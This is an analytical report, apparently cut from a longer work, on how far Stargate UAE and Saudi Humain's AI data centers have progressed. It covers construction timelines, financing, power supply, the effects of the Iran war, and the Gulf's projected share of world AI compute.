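That inference is based partly on a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman project ran more than a year late and is now due in December 2026. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's, but they were going up faster. Epoch AI concluded that both sites were on track for December 2026.

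If the Abu Dhabi buildings had only kept pace with Ajman, they would open between March and June 2027. To open in December, they must have made up the whole gap since the last image. They may have, since they went from bare ground to partly built in about five months. But Epoch AI doesn't say why Ajman was late. If the cause was something that both sites need, such as grid connections or electrical equipment, Abu Dhabi could have been delayed too, however quickly its buildings went up.

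Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026) has newer information about Ajman. The Emirati newspaper obtained a report prepared for a Gulf data center association, which covers a 100 MW Khazna project in Ajman that is probably the one Epoch AI means. Khazna is building it in stages of 20 MW and had handed only the first to the customer by mid-November, so the project may not be finished in December either, unless the other stages follow very quickly. Stargate UAE could also open in stages, in which case the first announcement might cover much less than 200 MW.

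### When the full gigawatt could be ready

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for the other 800 MW, eight more buildings of 100 MW each start construction in December 2025 and take a year and a half, so the cluster reaches 1 GW around mid-2027. Epoch AI thinks a more realistic schedule would stagger the work over several months, as the builders did in Abilene, and its median estimate for reaching 1 GW is January 2028.

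The year and a half is how long the first two buildings will have taken to build if they open in December 2026. This is also a projection, so a delay to the first 200 MW would make the estimate for the rest less plausible. If the first two buildings open three to six months late, their construction time rises to 21 to 24 months, and the optimistic case moves to the last four months of 2027.

Even with the shorter construction time, work on all eight buildings would have needed to start by about July 2026 for them to be ready in January 2028. The November 2025 image shows no clear sign of them, and figures in Al Bayan suggest that construction of most had still not started a year later. According to the association's report, Khazna had 360 MW under construction nationwide. If this includes the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE and the remaining 80 MW in Ajman, only 80 MW is left for everything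 else.

The association may count a building only once work is well advanced, so some of the eight could be at an early stage. But Khazna's plans also suggest a later date. According to the same report, the company has 286 MW in operation and aims for a total of 1 GW by 2027. That would add about 714 MW across all its sites, less than Stargate UAE alone would need.

The report also mentions a plan to add 250 MW every quarter once the first phase is open. At that pace the cluster would pass 1 GW about a year after opening. But the next 250 MW would be due in early 2027, and Khazna does not seem to have nearly that much additional capacity under construction.

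January 2028 therefore looks too early. Eight buildings started in December 2026 would be ready in about June 2028 if each took a year and a half, and staggered work would take longer. This is closer to the target Khazna's chief executive gave in October 2025, to finish the cluster within three years.

### Whether the first 200 MW is running

The companies' statements are optimistic but give few details. In September 2026 OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress on the infrastructure", according to The Straits Times. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that G42 still expected the first 200 MW to start operating in 2026 but had given no specific date. A start in the last quarter of the year was likely, according to the association's report, which Al Bayan covered on 16 November. A week later Epoch AI still listed the site's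 current power as zero.

Stargate UAE's opening would normally be big news, since two presidents attended the project's unveiling, but the war makes the lack of an announcement harder to interpret. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces named the site as a potential target in a video, so the partners now have a reason not to publicize when it starts running.

An announcement also wouldn't show how much of the site was in use. Completed buildings may still lack chips, and the published licences for G42 covered only about a third of the chips that 200 MW needs. Newer satellite images could show whether the cooling equipment is in place. Thermal images would be better evidence because running computers give off heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a data center has started operating. For now, the evidence fits an opening any time between December 2026 and mid-2027.

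Stargate UAE's first two buildings, at 200 MW, would increase the UAE's operating data center capacity by 42 percent. Al Bayan puts that capacity at 475.8 MW across 26 data centers of all kinds.

### Saudi construction contracts

For Saudi Arabia, the most useful records are tenders, contracts and loans. A tender is an invitation to bid, so it shows that a developer has a project ready for contractors to price, but not that anyone is building it.

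Of Humain's larger projects, the 100 MW project at Oxagon, started in September 2026, has the clearest evidence of construction. MEED reports that it should be available in 2028. DataVolt and Neom, the development that includes Oxagon, originally agreed in February 2025 on a first phase of 1.5 GW, 15 times as much, that would be operational by 2028.

In Riyadh, Humain is further behind. *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (MEED, 16 October 2026) reported a tender for the 100 MW Al-Saad data center, with an option to expand it to 200 MW. The contract covers engineering, procurement and construction, and MEED estimates its value at $1 billion. That is close to the $1.2 billion Epoch AI would expect for the land, building and utilities of a site with 100 MW of IT power. Servers and networking would add about $2.6 billion, so the tender almost certainly doesn't include the chips.

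According to Nexithon Technologies, Humain expanded an AI data center contract with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems from 50 MW to 250 MW, at a value of more than SR 8.77 billion ($2.3 billion). Edarat has a $52.7 million contract to design and supervise a "200MW expansion". Going from 50 to 250 MW also adds 200 MW, so the two contracts probably cover the same project, and their capacities shouldn't be added together.

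Humain's 6 GW campus is the largest project and the least advanced. MEED describes its infrastructure contract as "early contractor involvement", an arrangement in which a builder usually joins before the design is finished to help plan the work and estimate its cost. The contract is evidence that Humain is seriously planning the campus, but it doesn't mean that 6 GW is under construction.

Oxagon, Al-Saad and the Al Moammar contract total 450 MW if none of them overlap. Of the three, only Oxagon's 100 MW is confirmed to have started construction. In November 2026, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) put Humain's 2030 target at 3 GW, up from the 1.9 GW reported in September. The three projects would supply 15 percent of the new target.

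Humain still has time to start more data centers, but it would have to build many at once. If each takes about two years to build, as Oxagon might, projects begun as late as the end of 2028 could open by the end of 2030. IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a newswire article, cites Saudi government figures of 68 MW of operating data centers in 2021, 440 MW at the end of 2025 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. The whole country therefore added 27 MW in that quarter. To reach 3 GW from almost nothing, Humain would need to add nearly 190 MW every quarter from 2027 to 2030, about seven times the national increase.

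### Loans for chips and grid connections

Humain's two November loans from the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) show how unevenly the buildout is progressing. CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) confirms that the chip loan covers about 25 MW of IT power and the grid loan covers up to 1 GW, also of IT power. The company and the fund announced the loans jointly, according to TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

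The chip loan probably won't pay for all the equipment. Per megawatt, it comes to $11.7 million, while Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost about $26 million. Unless Humain is getting its chips very cheaply, it will have to find more than half the money elsewhere.

Financing the grid so far ahead of the chips still makes sense because, according to IT Business Net, large transformers take two to four years to arrive. The same article describes tenders in the first half of 2026 for two substations and a supply point rated at 2,000 megavolt-amperes, or slightly less than 2 GW of usable power. At the efficiency Infra asks of its borrowers, 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.4 GW of supply, so equipment of this size could provide it with some capacity to spare. It is not public whether the grid loan pays for this equipment.

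The signed loans are also smaller than first planned. In January 2026 Humain and Infra agreed on non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion to support up to 250 MW of data centers, according to a press release carried by SpaceDaily (2026). The November loans provide 56 percent of that money but chips for a tenth of the megawatts. Nexithon Technologies notes that the two sides haven't disclosed how much Humain has borrowed so far. The 25 MW is therefore an upper estimate of what the chip loan has paid for.

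Humain is also getting SR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) from the oil company Saudi Aramco, which recently took a 49 percent stake, according to Arab News. In September, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Humain hoped to raise a $2.5 billion fund for new data centers. At Epoch AI's average costs, Aramco's contribution would pay for about 70 MW of data centers with chips, or 220 MW without them. The buildings for 3 GW of IT power would cost about $36 billion, so Humain will need much more outside money or tenants that pay for construction.

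### Capacity at each stage

Neither country publishes a total for AI data centers alone, so the national figures in the table also include ordinary ones. Al Bayan does not specify whether its figures mean IT power or facility power. All the data centers running or under construction in the two countries total about 1.85 GW, a sixth of the roughly 11 GW announced for the UAE campus and Humain.

| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Source |
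|---|---|---|---|
| Announced AI capacity | 5 GW, no completion date (May 2025) | Humain: 3 GW by 2030 (November 2026); more than 6 GW by 2034 (September 2026) | U.S. Department of Commerce; Arab News; Hancock |
| Under construction, main AI projects | Stargate UAE: 200 MW (November 2026) | Oxagon: 100 MW (September 2026); Al Moammar contract: up to 250 MW, start not confirmed | Epoch AI; MEED; Nexithon Technologies |
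| Under construction, all data centers | 416.5 MW (November 2026) | 485.9 MW (November 2026) | Al Bayan |
| Operational, main AI projects | Stargate UAE: 0 MW (23 November 2026) | Humain: some AMD chips running, no total in megawatts (September 2026) | Epoch AI; Evertiq |
| Operational, all data centers | 475.8 MW (November 2026) | 467 MW (first quarter of 2026) | Al Bayan; IT Business Net |

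## Models of speed, cost, power and war disruption

The UAE's main advantage as a place to build AI data centers appears to be speed rather than cheap power, and a long war with Iran would more than cancel that advantage. These results come from a financial model that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published in June 2026. The model leaves out Saudi Arabia, where a larger uncertainty is how the grid would supply several gigawatts of new demand.

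### How the Carnegie model works

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated what the same data center would be worth in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The data center is hypothetical. It has a capacity of 100 MW, which the authors call large but no longer frontier-training scale, and runs Nvidia's GB200 chips, the forerunners of the GB300. A hyperscaler builds it on a new site and pays for it out of profits. The authors then calculate its life-cycle value:

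life-cycle value = 12 years of cash flow + 8 × average yearly earnings, all discounted at 6% a year

The second term is what the business would be worth after the twelve years. At a 6 percent discount rate, $1.06 earned next year is worth $1 today.

The paper assumes each chip earns $10 an hour at first and is busy 70 percent of the time, so the site takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Rental prices then fall as better chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. Equipment costs come from Epoch AI. The paper adjusts construction costs for each country and adds electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes, but assumes the same revenue everywhere.

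The remaining input is time to power, the months from a project's approval to its first running chips. The model averages two cases: waiting for a grid connection, and running gas turbines or engines on site until the connection is ready. It leaves out early permitting and site selection, and allows another year from the first chips to the full 100 MW.

### What a delay costs

The table shows how much various changes would reduce the value of an American data center, which is about $10 billion in the model.

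| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

A one-year delay costs a site more than a doubling of electricity prices would, because electricity is a small expense compared with the revenue from the chips. In the model, it costs less than 5 percent of an American site's annual revenue.

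Almost all of the loss from a one-year delay comes from discounting. The loss is about 5.5 percent in the model, and pushing every cash flow back by a year at a 6 percent discount rate lowers its present value by 5.7 percent. The actual loss could be higher for an AI developer that falls behind its rivals while it waits, or for a company that pays interest on loans, such as Humain, which is borrowing to build. At a 10 percent cost of capital, the same calculation gives a loss of 9 percent.

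### How fast the UAE builds

Before the war, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a project in the UAE would take about 22 months to start operating, the shortest time among the ten countries compared. The United States came second at 24 months, and Germany was last at 42. The UAE also ranked first in life-cycle value, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States.

This lead is uncertain. The 22-month figure rests largely on Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE, which was still unfinished, so it is not independent evidence of when that project will open. The paper expresses only moderate-to-low confidence in its timelines outside the United States and calls the model's conclusions "necessarily tentative".

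The American figure also depends on judgment. In Epoch AI's data on 20 American projects, those with on-site power took 13 months on average and those on the grid took 25. The American figure adds five months to each, making them 18 and 30, partly because grid queues are getting longer and partly because Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects. Those are good reasons, but without the adjustment the American average would be 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE's.

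Two months explain only part of the 3.5 percent. If three months cost $178 million, two should cost about $120 million, or 1.2 percent. The rest presumably comes from differences in taxes and other costs, or from the model's discounting by whole years. Under that method, a small shift in the schedule can move a large purchase of chips into another year and distort the result.

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the research organization GovAI, estimated that a 100 MW data center would cost about the same in the UAE as in the United States. Construction was cheaper in the UAE, and energy was cheaper in the United States. GovAI called its estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a data center of 100 MW or more in the UAE. It also did not model how long a grid connection takes. If total costs are about equal, the case for building in the UAE depends heavily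 on speed, subsidies and customers.

Revenue from customers has the largest effect on a data center's value in the Carnegie model, where 5 percent more revenue raises that value by 8.5 percent. A site in the UAE would therefore lose its whole advantage over an American one if its revenue were about 2 percent lower.

### The war scenarios

Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated the 3.5 percent advantage assuming no war. They also modelled a short war and a prolonged one, and describe the results as highly uncertain.

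| Scenario | Added delay | Added construction cost, excluding IT | Yearly war insurance | UAE compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% ahead |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% behind |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital cost | 7.8% behind |

A short war lowers the UAE's position by 5.2 percentage points. Based on the American delay costs, about 3.5 of those points come from the six-month delay. A prolonged war lowers it by 11.3 points, only about half of which come from the one-year delay. The rest come from insurance and construction costs, so finishing on time would not be enough to restore the UAE's lead.

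The insurance assumptions may be too low. The paper cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting started, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. That 5 percent rate is five times the one in the paper's prolonged scenario. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of 100 MW of facility power at $3 billion, so full cover at 5 percent would cost $150 million a year. Twelve years of those premiums would have a present value of about $1.3 billion before tax, more than the cost of an 18-month delay. However, prices from the start of a war are unlikely to last twelve years, and an owner could insure only part of the site.

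The war can also slow construction directly. It has disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which makes it harder to bring in materials, and the danger may keep engineers and construction managers away. Stargate UAE's first buildings had some protection from shipping delays. According to Informa Connect, G42 said in October 2025 that it had already procured all the equipment with long delivery times and that the first mechanical systems had reached the site. But "procured" may only mean ordered, so some of that equipment may not have arrived by the time the war began in February 2026.

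The first 200 MW appears so far to have been delayed by less than the short-war scenario assumes. An opening in December 2026 would be about three months later than the third-quarter date that Mubadala's chief gave a year earlier, and an opening in mid-2027 would be about nine months later. Nobody has published a breakdown of the causes, so some of this could be ordinary construction delay.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

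In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Stargate UAE site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also come under attack, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first Iranian strikes. By September, besides spreading the 5 GW over several sites, they were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, which are mainly in the country's north and northeast. Three sources said the redesign included missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

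G42 said work was progressing as planned, but that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. The statement neither confirms nor rules out a move.

Reuters' sources expected the first phase, by which Reuters means the whole gigawatt of Stargate UAE, to stay where it is. The 800 MW that follows the first two buildings should therefore stay there too, so the redesign mainly affects the other 4 GW. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs and schedules.

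If the authorities approved a new site in January 2027, it would get its first chips around November 2028 under Carnegie's pre-war timeline of 22 months. The war scenarios add 6 to 12 months, which moves that date to between May and November 2029. A 100 MW site would need another year after that to fill up, and underground construction would probably take longer. Developers could work on several sites at once, but each would need its own grid connection and defenses. Little of the 4 GW is therefore likely to be running before 2029.

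### Electricity for the UAE campus

One gigawatt (GW) of constant demand uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, so the full 5 GW campus would use 43.8 TWh if it ran nonstop. That is about a quarter of the 173 TWh that Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* gives for national demand. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) likewise estimates that the campus could use a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The campus would use more than the country's Barakah nuclear plant produces, which is about 40 TWh a year.

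The campus's share of UAE electricity demand depends on whether the 5 GW is IT power or facility power. If it is IT power, and cooling and other overhead add 40 percent, the campus could use up to 61 TWh a year, or 35 percent of current demand. If it is facility power and the site runs at 70 percent of capacity on average, the share falls to 18 percent. The National (2026) reported in January that the UAE's peak load had passed 16 GW. Using 16 GW as the base gives a misleading share of almost a third, because current demand of 173 TWh a year implies an average load of nearly 20 GW, and the peak must be well above 16 GW.

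Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, does not seem to expect the campus to be near this scale by 2030. It forecasts that all data centers in the UAE together will use just over 6 TWh that year, up from 3 TWh in 2025. Stargate UAE's gigawatt alone would use 6.1 TWh a year at 70 percent of capacity. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that national electricity demand will reach 225 TWh in 2040, 52 TWh more than now, and the full campus would take up most of that growth.

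Other forecasts are higher. Aletihad, an Emirati newspaper, reported that data centers' yearly electricity use would rise from 5.6 to 12.6 TWh by 2028. The increase equals about 800 MW running nonstop, enough for most of Stargate UAE but none of the other 4 GW. The starting figure looks high, since 5.6 TWh requires an average load of 640 MW and the country had only 476 MW of data centers operating in November 2026. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) dates Wood Mackenzie's forecast to March 2026 and says data centers could take a far larger share of demand and may require more gas turbines.

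The UAE plans to add 21.7 GW of generating capacity by 2030, including 12.1 GW of solar, according to Aletihad. Solar farms there produce 20 to 25 percent of their maximum output on average, so the new ones would supply only 2.4 to 3 GW around the clock, even with perfect storage. The other 9.7 GW could in theory power the campus, but the rest of the country will need some of it.

Gas turbines are the obvious way to fill a power gap, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large ones take two to three years or more to deliver. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. Unless the UAE has already reserved turbines, a gas plant planned now might not supply power before 2029.

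The UAE government has unusual control over how fast AI projects get power. Officials can tell state-owned utilities to put these projects first, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. But Wood Mackenzie notes that the UAE does not allow data center operators to sign long-term contracts with independent power producers, which is how large cloud companies usually get new wind and solar farms built. Operators have to wait for the government to build new plants, except for those on or directly connected to their sites.

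### How much power Saudi Arabia would need

The Saudi energy research center KAPSARC has published scenarios for 2030. In Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Energy*, the figures cover all data centers, including ordinary ones:

| Scenario | Capacity in 2030 | Electricity use | Share of Saudi demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major AI expansion | 1,050 MW | 10.2 TWh | 2.8% |
| AI projects in permitting or early construction | 2,000 MW | 20.2 TWh | 5.5% |
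| Every announced AI project | 4,100 MW | 42.2 TWh | 11.6% |

The 11.6 percent figure is an upper limit, because it assumes developers finish every announced AI project by 2030. The scenarios are described as "what-if" analyses rather than predictions. More efficient cooling and hardware would reduce electricity use by 13 percent, to 36.8 TWh in the highest scenario.

The base for these percentages may be slightly too low. It matches the 365.4 TWh for 2030 that KAPSARC's *Study finds unprecedented change in demand for electricity in Saudi Arabia* projected while Saudi demand was stagnating. If that projection left out the AI buildout, adding the new data centers to the total would lower the highest share to about 10.4 percent.

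Construction is much closer to the lowest scenario. The 467 MW in operation and the 486 MW under construction come to 953 MW.

*Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reported on 5 December that the kingdom aims for 3 GW of data center capacity by 2030, about midway between KAPSARC's upper two scenarios. Data centers may require 2.5 to 5 GW of additional generating capacity by then, close to the average loads of 2.3 and 4.8 GW in those scenarios. In *The gigawatt bubble*, the consultancy Strategy& expects less growth, with 4 GW or more of data centers across all six Gulf monarchies using 3 to 5 percent of the region's electricity in 2030. It warns that governments could build power plants for data centers that are never built.

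Saudi Arabia's planned grid expansion appears large enough for the data centers. Alshehri and colleagues list a target of 130 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, with 44 GW already tendered, and an increase in transmission lines from about 96,000 to 160,000 km. Storage is a tighter limit. The country's 2030 target of 48 gigawatt-hours of batteries could run the data centers in the highest scenario for only ten hours, less than a winter night, even if nothing else drew on the batteries. Gas or oil plants would have to supply much of the power after dark.

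### Why cheap tariffs may not last

Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* says that industrial customers in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi pay about 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that subsidies help keep these prices low. The Saudi rate for cloud computing is 4.8 cents, which Marks compares with an American industrial average of about 9 cents. GovAI still found American energy cheaper, possibly because developers in the United States can choose states with low prices and because cooling takes more electricity in the Gulf.

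The Saudi rate may not apply to the new AI sites. Alshehri and colleagues used it because it was public, and noted that the government had not yet decided what data centers would pay.

Today's low tariff is also a poor guide to the cost of new supply. Marks explains that published prices reflect the average cost of the existing system. Gigawatts of new demand require new power plants, transmission lines and desalination for cooling water, all at current prices. If the tariff stays below the cost of new supply, the state loses money on every unit of it sold. Marks argues that the state can absorb this loss while data centers use 1 percent of the country's electricity, but that at 11 percent it may have to pass the cost on to industry, households or the data centers.

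EnterpriseAM puts the cost of Saudi solar power at about $15 per megawatt-hour alone, but $70 with enough batteries to cover up to 99.5 percent of a data center's basic demand. The cloud tariff is equal to $48, so the state would lose $22 on each megawatt-hour of solar power with batteries. At that rate, it would lose about $60 million a year on the 2.8 TWh that Saudi data centers used in 2024. In KAPSARC's highest scenario, the loss would be over $900 million a year, before the cost of new transmission lines. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because power from existing gas plants could be cheaper.

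A higher electricity price would affect the companies that rent the data centers much less than the subsidy would affect the Saudi budget. Alshehri and colleagues found that doubling the tariff would raise the cost of computing by at least 10 percent, and their inputs imply closer to 20. But they assumed a data center costs $10 million per megawatt, while Epoch AI's figure with current AI chips is $38 million. With the higher figure, doubling the tariff adds only about 6 percent.

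The Carnegie model supports the same conclusion. It uses an American electricity price of 7.5 cents, and doubling that price would add $441 million to the lifetime cost of a 100 MW site. An increase of 2.2 cents, enough to cover the gap between the Saudi tariff and solar with batteries, would add about $130 million. Opening three months late would cost $178 million, so a developer would do better to pay full price for power that is ready than to wait three months for subsidized power.

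## The Gulf's share of world AI compute

If the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE opens in December 2026, as Epoch AI expects, it will provide about 0.6 percent of the AI compute running worldwide. On mid-range assumptions about construction, the UAE and Saudi Arabia together would have a similar share at the end of 2028 and about 1.1 percent at the end of 2030. Finishing the whole 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's 3 GW by then would raise their share to about 3 percent.

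### Two ways to count the world's compute

One method starts from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses mostly revenue, prices and analysts' reports to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then converts them into H100e. These five companies account for most of the world's AI compute, so the total misses little. But it includes chips that haven't been installed yet and doesn't subtract retired ones. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Sales figures also don't show where the chips ended up.

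The other method adds up known clusters. It shows each site's location and usually its owner but leaves out most of the world's chips. In November 2025 the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) held about 2.5 million H100e, a sixth of the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. Coverage also varies by country. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

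The Gulf's share of AI compute looks larger in counts of known clusters, because most of its compute will be in a few well-known projects, while much of the rest of the world's is in data centers that nobody tracks. The sites on Epoch AI's list of large data centers, with projections from June 2026, add up to about 13 million H100e at the end of 2026. Stargate UAE's first 253,000 H100e are 2 percent of that total, more than three times their share of all compute in operation.

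Some published rankings are wrong. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, ranked the UAE second in the world, with more than 23 million H100e from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to equal about 122 H100s, but a GB300 equals only about 2.5. The UAE total is also more than Epoch AI counted worldwide in November 2025.

### The world total and its growth

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. Stargate UAE's share of world compute should be based on the running total, because its own capacity is counted only once it is running.

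Some estimates of growth in AI compute measure the total stock, and others measure the chips added each quarter. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate that quarterly additions had doubled every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

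These figures give a rough estimate of the stock at the end of 2026. The stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, so about 13 million were sold that year. Multiplying those sales by 2.5 gives 33 million for 2026 and a total of 53 million, of which about 42 million would be running after a three-month lag. The total would grow 2.7 times in 2026, close to the 2.6 times that Epoch AI's *AI chips* gave in November for growth in compute capacity.

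If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will reach 136 million H100e at the end of 2027, with 108 million running, and 345 million at the end of 2028, with 273 million running. Money may run out before then. AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by five of the largest American technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Slower growth elsewhere would increase the Gulf's share even if no extra chips arrived there.

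### Shares by country

As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the compute in known advanced clusters was in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gave China 15 percent, the European Union less than 5 percent and everyone else, including the Gulf, 5 percent.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported, based on customs records and China's own chip production, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves about 18 percent for other countries, nearly twice the share in MUFG's figures. Some of the difference may be real growth, but a list of known clusters probably also misses many smaller sites outside the two leading countries.

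Customs records are also incomplete. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this mismatch as consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

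The Gulf's present share is tiny. The only delivery with a published number, Microsoft's 6,800 H100e in the UAE, was 0.04 percent of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. If all the chips covered by licences with published numbers were running at the end of 2026, they would total 203,000 H100e, or about 0.5 percent of the world's compute at that time. The true share is probably between these two figures, unless American companies have used the July 2026 licence exemption to import chips very quickly.

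### Published forecasts for the Gulf

Most forecasts group the Gulf with other countries. In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), which considers the Gulf separately, Josh You doubted that the region was ever going to host more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers, even without the war. That figure is a loose upper limit, not a count of projects. Josh You set it by size, reasoning that the Gulf monarchies have energy and money but only about 2 percent of world GDP, and far less electricity, labor and land than the United States, Europe or the rest of Asia. The article also suggests that companies plan data centers in the Gulf partly to stay close to investors there.

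Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe and AI, starts from data center projects. It forecasts that the world's AI data center capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. In this forecast, annual growth slows from 2.2 times to 1.25 times because chipmakers can't get enough of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and countries outside the United States, China and Europe end up with about 11 percent of the total.

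Europe 2031 doesn't give the Gulf its own share, but it lists 5 GW of announced projects in the UAE and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia, out of almost 24 GW in six countries. Those 8.5 GW would be 2.3 percent of the forecast world total of 370 GW. The forecast's 11 percent share is 41 GW, so it must include many unlisted projects. If the Gulf made up the same proportion of the 41 GW as of the 24 GW, it would have about 4 percent of the world total. Both estimates assume that the Gulf projects get built, and Europe 2031 says that multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may be riskier than in the United States or Europe.

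The draft chip deal of May 2025 implied a much larger share. Its quota of 500,000 chips a year, at 2.5 H100e each, comes to 1.25 million H100e, or more than 9 percent of what the world bought in 2025. The same shipment would be about 4 percent of estimated sales in 2026 and 1.5 percent in 2027, though the share would have fallen more slowly if later shipments had contained faster chips. Still, someone who took the quota at face value in 2025 could reasonably have expected the UAE to become one of the world's main locations for AI compute.

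### Stargate UAE's share

The calculation for a single site is simple:

share = H100e running at the site ÷ H100e in the world

Nearly all the uncertainty in the share comes from the world total. The table divides Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE (253,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2.02 million in January 2028) by four different figures for that total.

| World total | World, December 2026 | First 200 MW | World, January 2028 | Full gigawatt |
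|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million in November 2025, doubling every 7 months | 54 million | 0.5% | 197 million | 1.0% |
| 15 million in November 2025, doubling every year | 32 million | 0.8% | 67 million | 3.0% |
| Newer figures, all chips sold | 53 million | 0.5% | 136 million | 1.5% |
| Newer figures, chips running | 42 million | 0.6% | 108 million | 1.9% |

Growth of 2.6 times in a year makes yearly doubling look too slow, so the 3 percent figure is hard to defend unless the buildout slows sharply in 2027. Doubling every seven months now looks slightly too fast.

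The last row compares figures on the same basis, but it has a wide margin of error. If the world total is off by a factor of 1.5, the first 200 MW's share could be between 0.4 and 0.9 percent. If the 200 MW is facility power, the site holds only about 163,000 H100e and its share is 0.4 percent. The 1.9 percent share for the full gigawatt also depends on it opening in January 2028, which is unlikely given the construction evidence.

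### Why late gigawatts count for less

A campus of fixed size accounts for a smaller share of the world's AI compute as other companies build more. How fast its share falls depends on whether the campus already has its chips.

Installed chips keep the same computing power while the world's total grows. Unless G42 replaced them, Stargate UAE's first 253,000 H100e would fall from 0.6 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2026 to 0.2 percent at the end of 2027 and 0.1 percent at the end of 2028.

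A delay matters less for a building that has no chips yet, because it will get newer ones when it opens. Data centers elsewhere will get newer chips too, so a late campus's share of world AI compute shrinks mainly because the world's AI power capacity grows in the meantime.

Europe 2031's forecast allows a rough calculation of this effect. If the annual growth factor falls by the same proportion each year, from 2.2 to 1.25, capacity rises from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 376 GW at the start of 2031, almost exactly the forecast's figure. This calculation also gives figures for the years in between. The table assumes that the forecast's figures refer to facility power and that Gulf sites need 1.4 MW in total for each megawatt of IT power.

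| | Start of 2028 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI data centers | 126 GW | 209 GW | 301 GW | 370 GW |
| Share of 1 GW of IT power in the Gulf | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Share of 5 GW of IT power in the Gulf | 5.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

Finishing Stargate UAE at the start of 2029 instead of 2028 would reduce its share of world AI compute by 40 percent. A one-year delay at the end of the decade would reduce it by only about 20 percent, because computing power in the rest of the world is forecast to be growing much more slowly by then. The Gulf projects are being delayed now, when a delay reduces their share more.

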